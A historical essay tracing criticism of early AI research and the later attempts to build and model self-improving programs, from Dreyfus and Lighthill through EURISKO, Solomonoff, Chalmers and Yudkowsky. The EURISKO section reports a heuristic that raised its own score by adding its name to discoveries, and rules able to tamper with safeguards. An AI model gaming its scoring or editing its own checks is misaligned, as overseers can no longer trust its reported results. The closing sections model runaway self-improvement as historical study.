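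In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook gave the difficulty a mathematical form. He studied lists of conditions on statements that can each be true or false. With a hundred statements there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers, or about 10³⁰, although a computer can quickly check whether any one of them meets all the conditions. Cook showed that a fast method for this kind of problem would give a fast method for every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. A method is fast in this sense if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that twenty other problems, including one about scheduling jobs and one about finding a route through a network, are hard in the same way. Mathematicians call such problems NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them, and most experts believe none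 exists, but nobody has proved it.

The Dartmouth proposal had asked for a theory of how much calculation a problem needs, and the theory of NP-completeness supplied a large part of it. It suggested that the combinatorial explosion was not only due to clumsy programming that a better general heuristic would fix. But the theory concerns the hardest cases, and a program may do well on the cases people care about. It also applies to people, who cannot find perfect schedules for large factories either. NP-completeness is therefore a reason to doubt that any general method will always find the best answer quickly, but not that machines can match humans.

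### The box in the pen

Machine translation ran into a different obstacle. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on it in the early 1950s, argued in 1960 that a fully automatic system could never produce high-quality translations. In his example, which Dreyfus quotes at length, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure for small children. Both readings are grammatical and a dictionary lists both meanings, but people choose the playpen without hesitating because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.

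A programmer could add a rule for this sentence, but Bar-Hillel thought any such rule would be arbitrary and useless on the next example. He also considered giving the computer a universal encyclopedia, but called this idea "utterly chimerical" because the number of facts that people know is in a certain sense infinite.

The example is good evidence that translation needs knowledge of the world, but much weaker evidence that a machine cannot have that knowledge, since people manage with finite brains. People don't need to memorize which objects fit inside which others, because they can work it out from the objects' sizes. For 10,000 kinds of object, a table of every pair would have about 100 million entries, while a list of sizes would have only 10,000. Bar-Hillel himself allowed for an exception when he wrote that machines would never consistently translate well unless their programs let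 them learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word".

He explained convincingly why his colleagues had expected success so soon. In the first year or so they had solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Anthony Oettinger, who had built a mechanical dictionary at Harvard in 1954, came to a similar view. Programs that listed every grammatical reading of a sentence revealed far more ambiguity in English and Russian than anyone had expected, and his laboratory stopped working on Russian to concentrate on English syntax.

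Even Bar-Hillel was too hopeful about an easier task, getting machines to read print. In 1959 he quoted a failed prediction that a machine would read a whole printed page at a glance within about two years of August 1957. He then passed on an estimate that a reliable and versatile print reader was five years away, which also proved wrong.

By 1964, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on translation research. That year they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs. In 1966 the committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It judged machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and recommended research on language and on tools to help translators.

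This was a judgment about whether the government was getting value for its money, whereas Bar-Hillel had made a claim about what was possible. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in a standard textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, that the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. That is a little too strong, because the Air Force began using a program called Systran to translate Russian in 1970. Its translations were poor but useful to readers who only needed to know whether a document was worth translating properly.

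### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Some early critics made weak arguments. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube claimed that machine intelligence conflicts with the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. As Muehlhauser points out, Taube never explained why a human brain should escape this limit if a machine can't.

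Dreyfus studied the programs much more closely. He taught philosophy at MIT, and RAND hired him as a consultant through his brother Stuart, a RAND employee. Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. Newell and Simon vigorously criticized what he wrote, according to Brey (2001).

He saw early success followed by unexpected difficulties in every branch of the field. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon had written that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be enough for a computer to discover an important theorem and compose significant music. In October 1960 their own chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would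 be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 machines were not doing so.

Two of Simon's former colleagues, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, a man who climbed a tree would be making progress towards reaching the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy and credited Bar-Hillel with identifying it. The fallacy is to assume that success on a simple case is the first step on a continuous path to the full goal.

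Dreyfus's comparison of AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon is a good warning but a poor argument by itself. Someone who builds a small rocket has not reached the moon either, but has taken a first step towards it. To show that AI research was more like climbing a tree, Dreyfus had to explain what would stop it, so he described three human abilities that he thought programs lacked.

*Fringe consciousness* is awareness of things a person is not attending to. Simon had recorded a chess player saying he noticed an undefended rook, then working through what he could do about it. Dreyfus pointed out that programs imitated only the working through, which he called "counting out". Cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention to the rook, without his having to check every piece in turn.

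Dreyfus also thought programs could not tell the essential from the inessential. GPS had a planning method for logic problems that ignored minor changes to a formula and concentrated on large ones. But Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program started. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight.

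The remaining ability was *ambiguity tolerance*. People make meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" can mean pressing up against someone or standing a mile away, depending on whether the speaker is talking to a child in a crowd or a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. Dreyfus argued that a computer needs everything made exact in advance, and that this is circular because the meaning of each word depends on a context made up of other words. He thought that recognizing faces and other complex patterns required all three abilities at once.

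He used the abilities to sort intelligent activity into four areas and say how well digital computers would do in each:

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic, where meaning and context don't matter | Memorizing nonsense syllables, translating word by word | Success |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | Success |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, planning the solution of complex problems | Limited success |
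| Non-formal | Riddles, ordinary language, recognizing distorted patterns | Failure |

In his book, Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, attributed the field's persistent optimism to four assumptions:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works with on/off signals, like the switches in a computer.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to separate pieces of information.
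- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can capture everything people know, even if people don't follow those rules themselves.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, which a programmer could in principle list.

An example from the 1965 paper helps to separate the psychological and epistemological assumptions, which are easy to confuse. A computer can solve the equations that describe how a chemical solution settles into equilibrium, but that doesn't mean the solution is doing calculations. In the same way, a program might match a chess master's moves without revealing how the master thinks. This is a serious problem for Simon and Newell, who wanted to explain human thought. An engineer who only wants good moves can ignore it, because he needs only the epistemological assumption.

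Dreyfus answered the engineer with the example of betting on horses. A bettor usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past performance, but sometimes the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish examining every fact that might matter, but if it is limited to a fixed list, it will sometimes miss the decisive one.

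### The replies, and a game of chess

Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) was the longest reply to Dreyfus. It is often abusive, but several of its points are good. Papert observed that human bettors also overlook decisive facts, so if a machine's occasional failures show that it is not intelligent, people are not intelligent either. He accused Dreyfus of comparing computers with an imaginary person who never misses anything.

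Papert also complained that Dreyfus took the failure of a particular method as proof that the problem was unsolvable, and that he ignored the size of computers. Dreyfus had claimed that checkers programs succeeded because they could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. With Papert's figure of about seven legal moves per position, that makes 8 × 10¹⁶ lines of play, which would take a computer more than 2,500 years at a million a second. Forced captures reduce the number in some positions, but Papert was right that nobody could run such a search. The number of lines of play grows exponentially with depth in checkers, as it does in chess, but more slowly.

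Papert answered the charge that AI had stagnated by comparing it with aviation. The pioneers built whole aeroplanes and flew them, while the engineers of the 1960s worked on specialized problems and could not have built an aeroplane alone. An outsider who counted only finished machines would mistake this for a lack of progress. But the comparison assumes that AI already had a working equivalent of the early aeroplane, which Dreyfus denied. Aeroplanes were flying before engineers began to specialize, whereas no one had built anything with general intelligence.

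Papert's most famous reply to Dreyfus was a chess game. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert had him play Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's phrase as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

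Dreyfus's defence holds for the sentence, which does describe the programs of the time, but it holds less well for the paper as a whole. The paper concluded that "the boundary is near", and Mac Hack had passed one likely place for the boundary within two years. Dreyfus had also contradicted himself, because elsewhere in the paper he called the obstacle in chess merely practical and said that only experiments could show how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics would go. The game proves little about the rest of his case, because a program that could beat him at chess still could not have worked out which meaning of "pen" was intended in "the box was in the pen".

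### Symbolic programs and all computers

Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic programs, which apply rules people have written to symbols people have chosen, has lasted well. Muehlhauser expected it to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues call it "very prescient" and think it could have improved the field if Dreyfus had been less antagonistic. Both judgements seem right about language and perception, where nobody managed to write down enough rules, but they are too favourable about chess.

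Dreyfus went wrong when he extended his conclusions to every digital computer. He did accept in the 1972 book that someone could in principle build an artificial person from components sufficiently like human ones. In 1965 he even granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics and chemistry of a brain. He thought this was hopeless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long.

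Dreyfus overlooked an option between rules written by hand and a simulation of every chemical reaction. A digital computer can run a neural network, in which each step is exact arithmetic but nobody has written a rule about rooks or pens. The network learns its own cues from examples, and many weak cues can influence the result together, which is at least a rough equivalent of fringe consciousness. Evidence of this option was available to him. An IBM 704 had simulated a perceptron for reporters in 1958, and Dreyfus himself discussed a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated its own tests for recognizing letters, although it recognized only five of them.

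In a 1988 essay, the philosopher Dreyfus and his brother drew a distinction that the 1965 paper needed, between researchers who treated the mind as a system for manipulating symbols and those who simulated networks of neurons and took learning as their model of intelligence. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judges that neural networks now outperform people in three of the four fields where Dreyfus saw stagnation, all except problem solving. This may overstate their performance in machine translation, but all these networks run on digital computers.

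### The Lighthill report

In Britain the most damaging criticism came from Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked him to assess the field and published his survey in 1973 with replies from researchers.

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, which aimed at practical jobs such as recognizing printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and human psychology. The B in Category B stood for both "building robots" and the "bridge" that this work was supposed to provide between the other two. Category B included machines that combined vision, movement, language and common-sense problem solving, so general-purpose intelligence belonged there.

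He thought that A and C were worthwhile, although their results had often been disappointing, and that each should be judged by the standards of the engineering or science it served. He saw little justification for B. Its general-purpose programs worked only in tiny artificial worlds, which he blamed on the combinatorial explosion. The programs that performed well relied on people to supply large amounts of knowledge about one subject. In a televised debate that year, he argued against Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory that the general-purpose robot was a mirage.

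McCarthy replied in a review that the classification left out the field's main work. In his view, AI studies how to represent information and solve problems, whether or not the results have an immediate use or resemble how a brain works. He considered this a science in its own right, which needs no bridge to justify it. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and the Dartmouth proposal supports this claim.

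McCarthy was more convincing than Lighthill about classification. Lighthill's categories had no natural place for a study of search, for example, which may apply equally to chess, factory schedules and human memory. But although McCarthy knew about the difficulty with general methods, he could not point to a general-purpose program that worked outside its small domain. He even wished that the inventors of new general methods would express their hopes more cautiously.

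### Was there an AI winter?

The histories that Muehlhauser compared disagree about the first "AI winter". Many histories say it began at about this time, when governments lost patience and cut off funding. Some date it from around 1973, when the US military research agency DARPA reduced its spending on AI. According to Russell and Norvig, the British government based its decision to end support in all but two universities on Lighthill's report. But Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He accepted that Lighthill had caused difficulties for basic research, but thought that the promise of applications had kept up total funding from government and industry.

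The cuts also had different causes. American translation research had lost its funding in 1966 because of the ALPAC report. The Mansfield Amendment, a law, pushed DARPA away from basic research of every kind and towards military projects, so part of this shift was unrelated to results in AI. Research on neural networks declined after Minsky and Papert proved in a 1969 book that simple perceptrons could not perform certain tasks, such as telling whether the number of marked points in an image is odd or even. Russell and Norvig say that funding for this research soon fell to almost nothing.

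The cuts therefore seem to have damaged basic research badly in some places, most of all in British universities. They are poor evidence that the whole field collapsed. They are also poor evidence about whether general machine intelligence was possible, because governments stop paying for promising research too when they want quicker results.

### The field corrects itself

Some of the sharpest criticism came from within the field. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that the field had always been "on the border of crackpottery". One of his targets was the habit of giving programs flattering names. A programmer who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" may mislead himself and his readers into believing that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone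 that it did. He thought the name General Problem Solver had caused a lot of needless excitement, and proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

Looking at what a program does is a useful test for claims of generality. The General Problem Solver (GPS) searches a network of possible situations, guided by differences between each situation and the goal. That description would not have led readers to expect the program to run a company.

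McCarthy also treated generality as an unsolved problem. He made it the subject of his Turing Award lecture in 1971, but could not write it up to his satisfaction and did not publish it until 1987. By then he thought that AI programs' lack of generality had been obvious in 1958 and 1971, and still was. The first symptom was that a small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting all of it. No one knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use when it needed to, either. Bar-Hillel had called a similar idea chimerical.

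Muehlhauser quotes Nilsson's recollection that AI researchers turned during the 1970s from general problem solvers to "expert programs", partly because general systems were so hard to build. An expert system contains rules that its builders collected from specialists in one narrow subject. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections, had about 500 such rules. Under a typical rule, a certain kind of blood infection, a sample from a normally sterile part of the body, and bacteria that probably entered through the gut were together fairly good evidence for a particular organism. To test a diagnosis, the program worked backwards through its rules and prompted the doctor for any facts it lacked.

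The rules limited the explosion by restricting the program to the few possibilities worth considering. They also made money. R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out the parts for each customer's computer, was saving an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. By 1988, DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 more in development, and the AI industry had grown from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions.

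None of this was progress towards generality. In a 1984 paper McCarthy described telling MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines. The program recommended two weeks of tetracycline, which would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of diarrhoea by then. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs, but nothing in it represented the doctor's aim of keeping the patient alive. R1 could not give medical advice at all. Except in a few projects such as Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which was designed to discover its own heuristics, developers had to interview specialists again for each new subject.

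Many people in the field understood this during the boom. A 1982 article in *Fortune* warned of the first-step fallacy and the "prohibitive economics" of the combinatorial explosion. At a conference panel in 1984, McDermott said that he and other experienced researchers were uneasy about inflated expectations and wanted to prevent an "AI Winter". The phrase comes from that panel. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about profitable narrow programs, not human-level machines.

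### What a one-year-old can do

Hans Moravec described a further problem in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He had learned it from experience with his robot, the Stanford Cart. In 1979 the Cart took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs, because it had to stop after every metre or so for ten to fifteen minutes to process its camera images.

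Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Like Michie, he thought people were too good at seeing and moving to notice how hard they are. Good's argument about the lizard had also started from evolution, but Moravec knew how hard it had turned out to be to reproduce a lizard's abilities in machines.

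This explanation does not fit spoken language well. Language is recent by evolutionary standards, yet the programmers of the 1960s failed at it as thoroughly as they failed at vision. A simpler explanation covers more cases. Checkers and intelligence tests come with the problem already stated, and a programmer can write down the rules, but nobody can write down how they recognize a chair or decide what a sentence means. Moravec's two examples of adult reasoning were therefore unusually favourable to computers. Adults probably learn much of what they know about the world, including whether a toy box would fit inside a fountain pen, from years of looking at and handling things, so Bar-Hillel's problem may be partly the same as Moravec's.

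## Self-improving programs and models of runaway growth, 1976 to 2024

Good and Minsky described self-improvement before anyone had a program that could do it. Samuel's checkers program changed the weights in its formula, but only Samuel could change how it did so. Douglas Lenat made the first serious attempt to go further, and it grew out of his earlier program for mathematical discovery. *AM*, his Stanford thesis (Lenat, 1976), treated such discovery as a heuristic search.

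AM, short for Automated Mathematician, explored mathematical concepts without being given a theorem to prove. It started with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and 243 heuristics for exploring them. One heuristic was to look for examples of a new concept, and another was to generalize any concept that had few examples. AM kept a list of such tasks, ranked them by the reasons for doing them, and worked on the highest-ranked one.

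*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) traces how AM went from combining sets to addition, and from addition to multiplication. A heuristic about studying the inverse of an interesting operation led it from multiplication to divisors. Another, about looking for extreme cases, led it from divisors to primes, the numbers with only two divisors. AM then restricted addition to primes and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

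Mathematicians already knew all of this, but Lenat had not told the program about numbers. After about 200 discoveries, it began to run out of good concepts and defined such things as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its concepts that were good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10. Lenat thought this happened because he had written the heuristics for sets, and numbers needed their own. When he added a few by hand, the share rose slightly. He then wondered whether a program could find new heuristics the way AM had found new concepts.

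### Rules that alter rules

*EURISKO* (1983) describes the design and results of Lenat's program of the same name. The program stores every concept as a record with named entries, which Lenat called slots. The record for a laser has slots for the kind of thing it is, its uses, and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic is also a record, with slots for the conditions it tests and the actions it takes. A heuristic for generalizing concepts can therefore take another heuristic as its input, so EURISKO needs no separate machinery for improving its own methods.

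In one case, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and EURISKO had another heuristic for generalizing anything with such a record. H12 applied only when several conditions held together, so EURISKO replaced the "and" between them with "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was useful no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions, and another was never to change the main connective in any slot. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It kept the first one and a variant of another.

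This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. One rule changed another, the change failed, and the failure led to new rules about how to change rules. To count as the loop that Good and Minsky had in mind, the new rules would also have to make EURISKO noticeably better at finding the next ones.

### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller. Players designed a fleet of up to 100 spaceships with a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 features, with roughly ten choices for each, so a single ship had about 10⁵⁰ possible designs, too many to search completely.

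Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game and a respectable fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The program altered the fleet, simulated a battle against the previous version and compared the winner with the loser. It then proposed several rules that could explain the result and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule fit, it designed fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. It simulated about 10,000 battles in all.

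The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a beaten fleet and the winners kept missing it. Lenat had never played the game before, but the fleet won the national tournament in July 1981, and most opponents gave up after a round or two.

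The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the contest. According to Johnson, that would not have been enough time to design the first fleet. But some of what EURISKO had learned still applied, especially a rule that the best choice for any feature was usually near an extreme but not at it. Lenat won again with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships, and the organizers told him that they would end the tournaments if he won a third time.

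The second win comes closer than anything else in EURISKO's record to a gain that builds on an earlier one, because a rule from the first year shortened the second year's work. But that rule was about Traveller and made EURISKO no better at inventing rules. Lenat acknowledged that the program had mostly found loopholes. One was clever but had no bearing on real navies. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

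Lenat also did a lot of the work. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and about every twelve hours he went through the results, deleting rules he thought wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and said neither could have won alone. He never reported an unsupervised run, so the 40 per cent is only an impression. His split also seems to leave out his choice of the game and the 146 concepts, which the win depended on.

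### Why EURISKO stalled

EURISKO's results elsewhere were weaker. It worked in eight fields, and in chip design it found a compact new device that combined two logical operations. In mathematics it ran for about 500 hours, considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None of these heuristics was a powerful one specific to sets or numbers, the kind that AM had lacked and that Lenat had built EURISKO to find.

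EURISKO's attempts to improve its own program went worse. It detected that one test for whether two items are the same was faster than another, and replaced the slower test with the faster one in its own code. A few of these replacements helped, but most caused errors. Lenat had also stored the procedure that ran the whole program in a form that EURISKO could rewrite. An improvement to that procedure would have helped everything else, but Lenat reported that rewriting it "has always resulted in bugs".

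In another failure, a rule inflated its own score. Soon after EURISKO began to produce heuristics, one of them reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000, and Lenat could not see what was good about it. He found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the rules could alter all of the code, they could also tamper with any safeguard he wrote, so he finally put a small part of the program out of their reach. Good had said in 1958 that a learning machine must be able to recognize an improvement, but EURISKO could recognize only a high score, which a rule could get without improving anything.

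In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown departed from Lenat's first diagnosis and concluded that AM had succeeded largely because of the language that described its concepts. AM stored each concept as a short program in LISP, a programming language that McCarthy had based on mathematical ideas. The definition of a "set of sets", for example, checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. If AM replaces "set" with "list", it gets a "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. Small changes to short LISP programs often produce good mathematics, so AM could find interesting concepts without much understanding.

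Small changes rarely worked on heuristics, because many took more than a page of LISP, and a small change to a page of code nearly always breaks it. Lenat split the rules into many more kinds of slot, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and altered rules began to work again. EURISKO still needed a new kind of slot, on average, for every seven heuristics it found. The program could sometimes propose one, but Lenat and his colleagues had worked out most of the scheme themselves over six years.

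This argument is convincing, and it weakens the case for recursive self-improvement. A program could search for better rules only if it described rules in a way that made good ones easy to find, and finding that way of describing them was the harder problem. Lenat noted that Amarel had made much the same point about puzzles in the 1960s.

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) reached a related conclusion after rebuilding parts of both programs at MIT. He argued that a program can continue making discoveries only if it can use its new concepts to form more. AM's step from sets to numbers did not meet this condition. The heuristic responsible replaced every member of a collection with the same token, so any collection of three things became three identical tokens. Lenat recognized these as numbers and named them, but the heuristic could do nothing further with them, and AM never used it again.

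Other researchers doubted that anyone knew what the programs had done. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used Lenat's thesis as an example of AI researchers' habit of building impressive programs without stating clearly what ideas they contained. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Lenat largely agreed, explaining that some of the 243 heuristics in the thesis were parts of larger pieces of code, so the program had about 150 rules, some of them very big. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure despite its successful behaviour, because nobody had done the follow-up experiments that would show why it worked and why it stopped.

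Such experiments were impossible with EURISKO because Lenat kept the code to himself. White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how it turned up in public archives in late 2023, and anyone can now run it. Until then, the main evidence for the twentieth century's most famous self-improving program was Lenat's own account. He was unusually frank about failures, which makes the account more believable, but it cannot settle how much of the success was due to him rather than the program.

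Lenat concluded that programs needed far more knowledge before they could learn much by discovery. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts by hand, and worked on it for the rest of his life.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

While Lenat was turning to Cyc, Solomonoff (1985), who had attended the Dartmouth summer, published *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. It calculated how fast self-improvement would proceed, which Good's argument had not done. Solomonoff did not base the calculation on EURISKO, which he thought had failed to devise good heuristics for itself. He expected a machine to work usefully on its own improvement only after someone had found a general theory of problem solving. He wrote that this might take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely.

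His calculation begins after that, when machines with roughly the ability of a human computer scientist exist and people can buy more of them. None of them has to be cleverer than a person, because the growth comes from numbers. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community as 1. Let x be the amount of computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff then assumed two things:

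- The community grows at the rate of spending multiplied by what the money buys: dc/dt = Rx.
- Computing power per dollar grows by a percentage each year that is proportional to the size of the community: d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

He chose A so that a community of size 1 doubles computing power per dollar every four years, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community of size 2 then doubles it every two years. Combining the two equations gives

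dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

The square matters because a larger community makes computer prices fall faster, and lower prices enlarge the community. For any positive level of spending, c becomes infinite in a finite time. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy a second community, this takes about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.4. (His printed figures are slightly higher.) Cutting the budget by 99 per cent therefore delays the result by only 17 years.

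Growth is surprisingly slow for most of the period. At the middle level of spending, the community has not quite doubled after five years and is about 11 times its original size after ten. It passes 100 times its original size about six weeks before the infinity point.

Solomonoff did not believe that growth would become infinite. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and he claimed only that growth by a factor of 100 was very likely. He expected the starting point in about 2025, based on the falling price of hardware. He admitted that the long decline in the cost of computing had depended on a series of new technologies, and that "we only have a faith based on performance of the past" that more would follow.

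The argument depends mostly on the second equation, which assumes that twice as many researchers always make twice as much progress, however much they have already discovered. The equation also leaves out any fixed time needed for experiments or factories. In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that one large machine would do better than a crowd of separate scientists, because its parts could share ideas that people struggle to put into words. That may be true, but discoveries could still get harder to make as they accumulate.

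The argument reached a wider audience through Vernor Vinge, who presented his paper on the coming "singularity" at a NASA symposium in 1993. He used the term for the point after which people's models for predicting the future stop working, because minds greater than theirs are driving events. Besides Good's machine, he described other routes to superhuman intelligence, including computer networks that become intelligent as a whole, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range that ends in a little over four years.

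Vinge supported the expected speed-up by comparing people with animals. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected minds greater than ours to bring a similar change. The comparison shows that a new kind of mind can speed things up a great deal, but it gives no rate for the next change, and Vinge did not offer a model like Solomonoff's.

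### One equation, three futures

The disagreement fits into a single equation. If I is the ability of the best AI systems at designing AI systems, then a simple model of the loop is

dI/dt = k·Iᵖ.

Here k is the speed of improvement at the start, when I is 1. The exponent p determines how the speed changes as the systems get better. Each time I doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2ᵖ. If p is 0, better designers improve the next system no faster than worse ones did.

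In the table, k is 0.1 a year, so ability initially grows at 10 per cent a year in every case.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

When p is below 1, progress continues forever but the percentage growth rate keeps falling. When p is 1, growth is exponential, as with compound interest. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises, and the modelled quantity reaches infinity after 1/((p − 1)k) years. Solomonoff's model behaves like p = 2 once the artificial community is large.

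Two effects determine p. Better designers get more research done in a year, which raises p, but the remaining improvements may take more research to find, which lowers it. Suppose that doubling I doubles the research done in a year, but that the next improvement of the same size takes 1.4 times as much research. The speed then rises by a factor of about 1.4, and p is about 0.5. If doubling I instead quadruples the research done, the speed rises by a factor of about 2.8, and p is about 1.5.

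The first row of the table shows that ability has grown by 10.25, 10.5 or 10.8 per cent after a year, depending on p. No existing measure of machine ability could tell these figures apart, so observing the first year of growth would not settle the question. The value of p may also change over time, and could fall from 1.5 to below 1 long before ability reaches infinity.

### Chalmers and Yudkowsky rebuild the argument

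The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued in three steps that people will build AI of at least human level, that this will lead to AI that surpasses the cleverest human, and that this will lead in turn to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Each step is conditional on nothing preventing it, such as a disaster, a deliberate ban or a lack of interest.

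For the second step, he added a premise that Good had left out. People must build the first human-level AI by an "extendible" method, one they can improve to produce something more intelligent. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to produce a genius. Writing programs or training a learning system looks more extendible. The premise answers the worry that the makers of the first machine might have been lucky by specifying what kind of success would allow further improvement.

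The last step depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes his later wording, that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If one generation is 10 per cent better than the last, the next will also be 10 per cent better. With generations of equal length, this gives the middle column of the table. The right-hand column also requires each generation to take less time than the one before, which Chalmers treated as a separate idea, the "speed explosion".

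Chalmers thought the thesis plausible because small differences in ability seem to have large effects on design. His example was Turing, who was not vastly cleverer than an average person but designed a computer, which the average person does not do. The example supports a large gain from one step in ability within the human range. But Turing was also working on a new problem with few competitors, and the example doesn't show how much a designer would gain from the hundredth improvement.

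He also addressed the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. His argument needs only an ability that helps a system produce more of that ability and brings other important abilities with it. EURISKO suggests why the second condition matters, because its skill at Traveller grew impressively but brought almost no other abilities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, focused entirely on the size of the returns on what he called cognitive reinvestment, in which a system uses its improved abilities to improve itself further. He began with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate how a small difference can decide the outcome. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, but it would have died away if the average had been below 1.

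The reactor also shows that delays can matter as much as returns. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, and without them the average was below 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached an average of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast for the same return.

Yudkowsky then described three possibilities. In a "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work. If the return on work equals its logarithm, a million units of work return 6, and reinvesting that 6 raises the next return to 6.000003. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up an economy that is already growing exponentially. In an "explosion", a system improves its own software, or acquires much more hardware, quickly enough to outpace everyone else.

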